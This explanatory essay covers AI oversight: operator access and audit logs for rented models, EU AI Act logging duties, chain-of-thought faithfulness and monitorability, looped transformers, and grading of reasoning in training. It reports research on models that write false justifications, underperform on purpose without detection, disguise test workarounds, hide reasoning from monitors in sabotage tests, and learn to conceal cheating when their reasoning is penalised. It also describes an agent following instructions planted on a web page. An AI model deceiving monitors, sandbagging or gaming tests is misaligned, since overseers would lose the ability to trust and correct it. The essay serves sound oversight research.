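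In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) describes an invented national payments operator that rents a model to sort disputed transactions and draft notes on them. The operator's regulator expects it to monitor and audit the system, but the vendor holds the weights, the servers and the internal traces, and may replace the model with a new version. Lim calls this partial access "bounded sovereignty". The operator can negotiate for logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls, but it usually can't monitor the model's internal traces without the vendor's cooperation.

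Lim distinguishes detecting a wrong action from preventing it. A log lets the operator see that the system has wrongly released a payment, perhaps within a second, but the money may already be gone. To stop the payment, the operator needs a gateway that holds each action until a monitor has checked it. The gateway works without access to the raw reasoning, so a company that lacks this access can still prevent some harm.

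Lim simulated 1.35 million invented dispute cases, using simple programs with set patterns of behaviour in place of AI agents. The simulation combined 20 levels of access with ten methods of control. Interventions succeeded 0.47% of the time without a gateway and 39.52% of the time with one. Serious failures fell from 5.53% of cases to 3.13%.

Logs of inputs and outputs made more difference to diagnosis, the ability to reconstruct a failure afterwards. The simulated operator could diagnose none of the failures without logs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete ones. Knowing the model version mattered even more. The operator could diagnose 5% of failures when the vendor could change the model without notice, and 83% when the vendor gave notice.

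As Lim acknowledges, these percentages are weak evidence about real payment systems. They also partly result from the simulation's design, which counts a failure as diagnosable only if the operator's level of access supplies enough evidence, so an operator without logs was unlikely to diagnose anything. And because Lim tested only some combinations of access, a difference that seems to come from one kind of access may partly come from another that tends to accompany it. But the distinction between seeing a failure and stopping it doesn't depend on the percentages, because a check that comes after an action can't prevent it.

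The effect of missing records is easiest to see in a slow failure. Lim imagines the system recommending holds on more and more payments to one type of merchant. With full access, investigators would read the internal traces and rerun the same version of the model on old cases. The payments operator has only its own logs, whatever its gateway captured, and a model that may have changed since the problem began. It can ask the vendor for help, but how soon it arrives depends on the contract.

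An operator that can't get better records can restrict the system's tools instead. In the simulation, this reduced serious failures from 4.48% to 0.60%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed successfully from 84.51% to 60.06%. Lim counts this loss of usefulness among the drawbacks of renting a model, along with the cost of building gateways and negotiating for audit rights.

The vendor's records are a poor substitute for the customer's because the vendor may not keep them for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Those agreements protect confidential data, but they also leave investigators without evidence they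 might later want.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires such logs, and it requires them only for "high-risk" systems. Help Net Security gives agents that score credit applications, filter job applicants or price insurance as examples. An agent that repairs billing software probably doesn't count as high-risk, but it might if the company also used it to decide which customers get credit.

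The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Under *Article 13*, the provider's instructions must, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

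Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, who must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the six-month period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

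Both retention duties apply only to logs under the company's control, so a deployer that never receives the raw reasoning has no duty to keep it. The vendor's position is less clear. Help Net Security points out that a general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk by itself, and that the company that builds a high-risk system on it takes on the provider's duties. On that reading, the vendor may hold the reasoning without being the system's provider, and neither article would require anyone to keep it.

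None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay partly to technical standards that weren't ready.

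Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change could matter a good deal to companies with older agents.

### The draft standards and the place of reasoning

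Two unpublished standards are meant to turn the general wording of Article 12 into technical requirements. CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on AI system logging, went out for comment in November 2025, with publication planned for June 2027. If both are published on schedule, providers will have about six months to adapt before the first deadline. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a finished standard, regulators presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements.

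CEN's draft would make some duties stricter. For example, if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep the logs until people could identify the harm and trace its source, which may take much longer than six months. The draft also has a section on protecting logs, while Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence. Help Net Security argues that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have altered it unnoticed, and that signed, chained receipts held outside the agent's reach would meet Article 12's aim. The first claim is a little too strong, since a court can weigh an imperfect record. The second doesn't account for completeness, since a company could still leave out events that Article 12 covers.

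None of the four articles expressly requires a system to record its reasoning. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 13 comes closer by requiring providers to describe, where applicable, a system's ability to supply information that helps to explain its output. It doesn't oblige them to build that ability or to keep the information it produces.

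A regulator could still argue that some agents need a reasoning log. If a provider can identify risky situations only by reading what the model writes before it acts, the first purpose in Article 12 might require keeping that text. CEN's draft gives this argument limited support. It defines an event as a change of state of any type, which is broad enough to include a model writing out its reasoning. But its general examples are changes in inputs, performance, security status and data quality. It also describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Inputs, actions, outputs and version numbers will often be enough to verify this.

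A provider that logs every action but none of the reasoning could therefore probably comply with the Act as it stands. Companies that want the reasoning recorded will have to ask for it in their contracts, and the provider may refuse.

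## How much of a model's reasoning its written reasoning reveals

A company that stores a model's complete raw reasoning in a hash chain may still draw the wrong conclusions from it, because a chain of thought is text the model writes, like its answers, and not a record of the computation that produced those answers.

Suppose the billing agent writes that the rounding error probably comes from the tax module. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the program runs all the text so far through the model's weights to get a list of probabilities for the next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The log keeps the chosen token but not the huge number of intermediate values, called activations, that led to it. A customer's remark in the fault report may already have tipped the model towards the tax module, and the sentence about binary fractions may have been only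 a plausible justification. In that case, the written reasoning could be correct without being how the model reached its answer.

Researchers use "faithfulness" for how fully written reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is a more practical notion, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning that leaves out half of what influenced the model is not very faithful, but it is still useful to a monitor if it mentions the model's plan to cheat.

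### Why written reasoning is informative at all

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to contain something useful. The authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The first reason is that hard tasks force a model to write down its working. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers in order. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through a written token, which enters at the first layer on the next pass. If the stack has L layers and each performs one step, the model can perform at most L dependent steps before it writes anything, and about L × T after it writes T tokens. With 100 layers and 1,000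 tokens, the limit rises from 100 steps to 100,000. The text therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through it.

People can usually read this working memory because models learn to write from human text. But the design doesn't guarantee that they can, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or sabotaged a task have often written out the plan beforehand. Korbak and colleagues also give the example of an agent that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to, which a record of the transfer alone would not have shown.

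Written reasoning can also show that a test is a poor guide to ordinary use. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports an OpenAI study of six models from November. Depending on the model, 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test contained a written suspicion that the model was being evaluated. The range was 4.6% to 23.5% in the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. These figures count only suspicions the models wrote down, so the true rates may be higher.

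A model's need to write out its reasoning is a firmer basis for monitoring than its habit of doing so, because the model can lose the habit while the need remains. But the need arises only on difficult tasks, and even then it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part might stay in the activations. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. An agent with permission to delete a customer database, for example, could delete it without any.

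Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty of the competition maths problems that a model could solve in a single pass with a 50% success rate, and expressed that difficulty as a length of time. The results, which OpenAI published in Astra's system card, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that the problems may have leaked into Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. If Astra's score is even roughly right, Astra can do without written reasoning on many tasks where Sol would have needed it.

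### Planted hints

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by planting hints in exam questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a log of the reasoning would have contained an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

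The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. This is worse than an omission, which leaves an investigator with an incomplete explanation. If the billing agent leaves out the customer's remark and invents a fault in the tax module, the investigator may try to repair code that was working.

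Both models are now old, and the questions were ones a model can answer from a hint without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues criticise most faithfulness tests for using simple questions like these and for not separating what a model has to write from what it tends to write. A 25% mention rate on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would reveal while planning something difficult.

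Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on a problem from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for students. The model tried n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The text contains no such examination, though the final answer was correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a fresh conversation, it judged the deduction obviously invalid. The paper attributes such shortcuts to training that rewards correct final answers but not sound or fully reported steps.

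### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an unmentioned hint is not always a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Any short text leaves out most of what happened in a large network, so some omissions show only that the account is incomplete. A hint can also shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model that has seen a hint towards answer C might examine C first, find a real argument for it and write that argument down. Those steps did lead to the answer, even though the model started with C because of the hint.

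Their evidence comes from small open models. As Exame reports, other measures of faithfulness cleared more than half of the explanations that the hint test had condemned, at least for some of the models. Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question many times, to see whether a hint that was missing from one chain of thought would turn up in another. Their measure, faithful@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of mentioning it, the measure would be

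faithful@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model mentions a hint in 13% of its attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 16 attempts is about 89%. In one test, the hint presented an answer as a professor's opinion. Over 16 attempts, the chance of at least one mention was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness.

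This is a good reply to the claim that written reasoning is mere decoration, but it is less reassuring to someone monitoring an agent. The billing agent repairs tax.py once, so the log contains one chain of thought for the repair, not 16. If that one omits the reason that matters, whether the account was unfaithful or only incomplete makes little difference to the monitor. An investigator can do more with the finding, because rerunning the agent several times on the same input might reveal an influence that the original record omitted.

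A model's uncertainty may help show when to distrust its written reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the unfaithfulness of answers with their entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. Less faithful answers tended to have higher entropy in every model and dataset, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were higher, from 0.48 to 0.88, for one component of unfaithfulness, an answer's dependence on logically irrelevant steps. Unfaithfulness over the whole chain of thought showed no clear connection with entropy. A company could use entropy this way only if its vendor supplies the probabilities, and many confident answers will still come with poor explanations.

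*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measurements that are easier to run. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the written reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in it. Any capable language model can score both from a standard prompt, so developers could compare successive models with little effort. But neither would detect a convincing justification that the model made up, because it would be easy to follow and include every step a reader needs.

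### Whether a model can choose what it writes

Omissions from a model's written reasoning are less worrying if the model can't choose what to leave out. Controllability is how often a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. A low value is reassuring, since a model that can't keep its reasoning in lower case on request probably can't keep incriminating remarks out of it either. A high value shows that the model can control its chain of thought, but not that it is inclined to hide anything.

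CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks published in 2026, tests whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its chain of thought. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction, such as to write only in lower case, to avoid certain words related to the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. The model passes if its chain of thought obeys the instruction. OpenAI reports Astra's results on the question-and-answer tasks, and found that results on these tasks correlate closely with results on the full set.

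The score depends a good deal on length, because an instruction is harder to keep following over a long text, so OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens (very roughly 600 to 900 words), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three datasets and for all eight types of instruction. AISI's test, which is not directly comparable, gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. AISI also found that control weakens considerably over longer reasoning. Since Astra tends to write less than Sol on the same task, comparing them at equal length probably understates how much more control Astra has in practice.

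An example from OpenAI shows how this could affect a log. Models were asked which official had been called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. The two older models discussed both the instruction and the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. A log of this exchange could be complete and unaltered and still contain nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

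Recalling a name doesn't require written reasoning, so OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning that it did need to write out. It asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems while doing a programming job. The problems were hard enough that each took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This fits the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons. Astra apparently can't yet control the reasoning it has to write out, even though it has gained control over what it writes out of habit.

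### Astra's monitorability

When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than Sol. Part of the evidence comes from tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything. Once Astra has finished a task, OpenAI puts a question about it to a monitor, which is another model. The question might be whether a planted hint affected Astra's answer, which theorem Astra relied on in a proof, or whether its code cheats. The monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or all of these.

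OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the share of positive cases it detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that detects 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything detects all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0.

On this measure, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra's reasoning helped the monitor less than Sol's did. Astra's score was also generally lower when the monitor saw everything, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. OpenAI says Astra has less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words, so both of Korbak and colleagues'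 reasons have weakened. OpenAI has not said enough to establish how much Astra's architecture and training contributed.

Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at greater length, but it remained in a few tests. In one, health questions contained a patient's opinion that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of that opinion. Chen and colleagues had found much the same failure in far weaker models. In another test, the coding tasks were impossible to complete honestly. Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

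In further tests, OpenAI told Astra to carry out a forbidden task and, in most cases, to keep the monitors from noticing. Astra's results varied with the task and with what the monitors could read.

| Astra's instructions | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also read the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target, with notice that a monitor reads its reasoning | Missed some successful attacks | Caught all of them |
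| Sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems in secret | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost none, when set to flag anything suspicious |
| Do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test, without detection | Caught less than 11% of the spoiled answers | Caught almost none |

The last row is the most troubling because developers rely on such tests to decide how dangerous a model is. In that test, a monitor reading Sol's reasoning caught nearly 100% of the spoiled answers. OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming covertly.

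OpenAI cautions that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. This caveat is fair, since a model that can deceive a monitor on request may never do so otherwise. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, so a company choosing between the two for its billing work might reasonably prefer Astra.

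The first row of the table doesn't quite fit the caveat, though. OpenAI had to order the attack because Astra seldom attempted one by itself, but in that version of the test it didn't tell Astra to hide the attack. It only mentioned that a monitor would read the reasoning. The monitor caught every successful attack when Astra wasn't told this. When Astra was told, it wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning at all. Knowing about the monitoring was not enough to make Sol try to evade it. A model might also learn from its training that people read its reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2025, in which case it wouldn't need to be told.

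The decline continued after Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) is more measured but describes the same trend. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

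### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

AISI found in an experiment that a monitor can miss more violations when it reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of GPT-6 Astra working in a security simulation that involved no real systems. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

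OpenAI published these figures in its system card for GPT-6.2. According to Exame, the card doesn't state how many records were compared or explain why the monitor did worse. If AISI used 40 independent records for each condition, the 95% margin of error on the 32-point difference would be about 20 points. With 400, it would be about 6. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference unless the sample was very small. A larger concern is that the result may not hold in another simulation or with another monitor.

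The two percentages also leave out false alarms. The reasoning may have led the monitor to clear more innocent records as well as more guilty ones. The monitor caught 81% of violations without the reasoning and 49% with it, so its score with the reasoning on OpenAI's measure, g-mean², could be at most 0.49, even with no false alarms. Fewer false alarms could therefore have made up for the missed violations only if the action-only monitor had wrongly flagged at least about 40% of innocent records.

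AISI warns of possible correlated failures, since models from the same family may share blind spots. Here the monitor and the model it checked were both versions of Astra, so the monitor may readily accept the kinds of arguments the other version tends to write. Giving the same records to another company's monitor could test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

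OpenAI's motive for the request is unclear. It may have been concern that others would train models on raw reasoning, which OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats as a safety risk because the copies could lack the original's safeguards. The explanation that most needed testing was a blind spot shared between OpenAI's models, and the request left that explanation the hardest for AISI to test.

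A persuasive account of the actions is another plausible cause. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra presented an unauthorised change as a permitted part of its legitimate work. A monitor that could read everything, including the change itself, did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. Human reviewers can be persuaded in the same way, especially if they read the agent's explanation before they look at the change.

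### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful one

The AISI result contrasts with OpenAI's tests, in which monitors that read the reasoning usually did better than monitors that saw only actions. Exame also mentions studies presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the written reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone had not revealed.

How much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning seems to depend on what the model's actions already show. If the question is whether a hint influenced an answer, the answer looks the same either way, and the reasoning may be the only evidence. But if an agent has copied a protected file, the record of its actions already contains the violation. The reasoning can then strengthen the case against the agent, but it can also supply an excuse. AISI's monitor caught 81% of the violations from actions alone,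 so adding the reasoning could raise that rate relatively little but could lower it a lot.

Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect because a spoiled answer looks like an honest mistake. The monitor therefore has to depend on the model's reasoning, and the model can leave any sign of intent out of its reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

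Written reasoning is most useful when the task is hard enough to require it and the model has no incentive to make it look good. Most of the encouraging results come from conditions close to these. The discouraging ones come mainly from tests in which the model had instructions to hide something, or at least had information that a monitor was reading, and could do the forbidden part without much written reasoning.

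Monitors also differ in how much weight they give a model's explanation. OpenAI's most successful monitor in the sabotage tests was looking for a known kind of misconduct and could flag anything doubtful, because false alarms mattered little. A monitor in daily use has to let most work through, so a good excuse is more likely to get past it. The published comparisons vary several of these factors at once, so they can't show how much each one contributes.

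To keep the reasoning from excusing an action, the company can run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the full record, and investigate whatever either run flags. With AISI's monitor, this rule would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because the second run could only have found more. The company would, however, have to investigate the false alarms from both runs.

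## Keeping reasoning and communication in human language

A monitor can read a model's reasoning only because the model writes it in words. A log could store long lists of numbers instead, and a hash chain would protect them equally well, but no reviewer could learn from them why the billing agent wanted to edit the tax module. Developers have reasons to move reasoning, memory and messages out of text, mainly to save money. Some of their training methods could also make the remaining text less informative, even if nobody intends this.

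### Passing through the same layers more than once

An ordinary transformer passes its numbers through its stack of layers once for each token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes them through some or all of the same layers several times before producing the token. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1, and the model produces a token only after the second pass, so it does 44 layers' worth of computation with the weights of 22. The idea dates from 2018, and in some versions the model sets the number of passes for each token.

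Looping raises the limit on how much a model can work out before it writes anything. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform at most about L × T dependent steps. If each token passes through all the layers R times, the limit rises to about L × R × T. With 100 layers and four passes, the model can perform 400 steps before its first token instead of 100, and reach 100,000 steps after 250 tokens instead of 1,000. It could then solve the same problem with a quarter of the text, though it may still write more.

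A looped model runs its loop inside the computation of each token, and, as Raschka points out, it can still use those tokens to write a chain of thought. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) therefore overstates the effect of looping when it describes the final answer as the model's only output in natural language.

Latent reasoning goes further by feeding a model's internal numbers straight into the next step instead of turning them into text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information to the next step, while a list of 4,000 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, can carry 64,000. The model therefore loses much less of its intermediate work, but it leaves no words for a monitor to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing line of research that replaces written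 steps with a small number of these internal states. It also cites attempts to translate the states back into text, which have recovered some of the intermediate calculations in small models that do mathematics.

Some designs combine written and latent reasoning. The "full-bandwidth transformer" that Raschka describes writes tokens as usual but also passes each token's final internal state to the next. In a model with about a billion weights, this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy. The shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so adding a latent channel doesn't always replace written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that nobody has confirmed that a frontier model uses latent reasoning, but they expect competition to encourage it.

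### How much computing looping saves

Looping most clearly reduces the memory needed to hold the weights. Nanbeige still computes 44 layers for each token, which takes about as much computation as running 44 separate layers. It also needs as much memory for the intermediate results kept from earlier tokens. Its developers tried sharing those results between the two passes, but the model performed worse. They also found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

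A fair test must therefore compare looped and ordinary models that use similar amounts of computing and memory. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, that did this with models of up to 54 billion weights. It estimated that looped models need about 6.8% to 18% less computing power to train to the same accuracy at predicting text. Kahn gives a much higher saving in computing power, 50% to 90% for the same performance, but doesn't name the studies behind it. SMELT is the better guide because it matched the models' use of computing and memory. If cost rises in proportion to computing power, looping would save $68 million to $180 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion.

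Looping also seems to help most with tasks where written reasoning is most useful to a monitor. In another study that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step maths problems.

### What is known about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused, but according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*, he didn't deny that Astra uses the technique. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This could describe a model that makes two passes through a stack as deep as GPT-4's, or one that makes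 a single pass through twice as many layers. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses some form of looping. Kahn treats it as a fact, and reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of it to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, wrote that the reported change might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI normalizes the technique, its competitors may loop more and more of their models' computation until nobody can follow the reasoning.

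The dispute is partly about why OpenAI measured a fall in monitorability in Astra. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributes the fall to the model's greater intelligence, though he is also "deeply worried" about losing chain-of-thought monitoring. Raschka agrees that capable models need less text because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. He points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and that nobody takes this as a sign that Sol's reasoning is obscure.

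OpenAI's staff have reason to favor this explanation, but evidence from other companies' models gives it some support. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. A decline in monitorability at three companies is unlikely to come entirely from one feature of Astra. But even if a model writes less only because it is more capable, the monitor has less to read.

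Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping directly using Ouro, a family of small open models that can run with different numbers of passes. They added the correct answer to each question as the user's guess, and in the hardest tests told the model to hide what had influenced it. Their score compares how often the model's reasoning acknowledges relying on the guess with how often it should, given how much the guess helped. If a model answers correctly 40% of the time without the guess and 80% with it, the guess accounts for at least half of its successes, so its reasoning should acknowledge relying on the guess in at least half of them. If it does so in only 30% of them, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

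When the smaller model made eight passes instead of its usual four and was instructed to conceal the guess, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The researchers' checks suggest that harder questions, lower success rates and shorter answers don't fully explain these declines. The score changed little on the other five kinds of task. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor.

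These models were small, and the falls appeared when one family ran well beyond its default depth, so they are weak evidence about Astra. But they suggest that the amount of computation before each token matters more than whether the layers repeat. An ordinary model with 200 layers can do as much unwritten computation per token as a model that runs 100 layers twice.

### Why grading the reasoning can backfire

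Developers could make written reasoning less useful through training, without changing the architecture. Suppose a developer rewards the billing agent during training when its repairs pass the invoice tests. The agent sometimes cheats by altering a test, and says so in its chain of thought. The developer reasonably decides to deduct 0.8 points whenever the agent mentions cheating in its reasoning. The average rewards, using invented figures, would be as follows.

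| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Reward before the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code honestly | 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and doesn't mention it | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If an agent is penalised for describing cheating in its reasoning, honest work earns more reward than openly described cheating, but unmentioned cheating earns the most. Training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, so the agent may learn to keep cheating and leave it out of its reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues for the warning that penalising particular content in the reasoning gives models an incentive to hide bad intentions rather than change their behaviour. Rewarding reassuring content would have the same weakness, because a model can write reassuring things whatever it does.

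The usual remedy is to keep the reasoning away from the program that assigns the reward. The developer can still read the reasoning, see that the agent alters tests, and protect the test files. But the reasoning may also drift from ordinary language if nothing rewards it for being readable. Davies and Bearman cite research in which frontier models used words in ways that people would find unnatural. They also mention that an OpenAI report on misaligned agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning. To track this drift, they want developers to publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Training models to raise the score would mean grading the reasoning again, so it is safest to use the score only for measurement.

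### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought. During some of its reinforcement learning, in which models try tasks and receive rewards, the language models that assigned the rewards had access to the reasoning. OpenAI found the error by building an automated detection system and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the error affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

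OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on monitorability, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, and the properties of the reasoning that it measured didn't change substantially. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

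Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised. Its remaining concern was about rare remarks. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its reward only in those attempts, that would be about 15 in every million attempts. This is too few to show up in the graders' average scores, and the monitorability tests might not cover such remarks, but the model could still learn to stop making them. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%.

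That chance is hard to reduce without knowing how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guesses the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the grade in 1% of the affected attempts, that 1% would amount to up to 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than in most published experiments on the subject. Redwood Research expects a monitor would still catch such a model if it tried to do damage. The greater loss would be of early evidence that the model had acquired bad aims.

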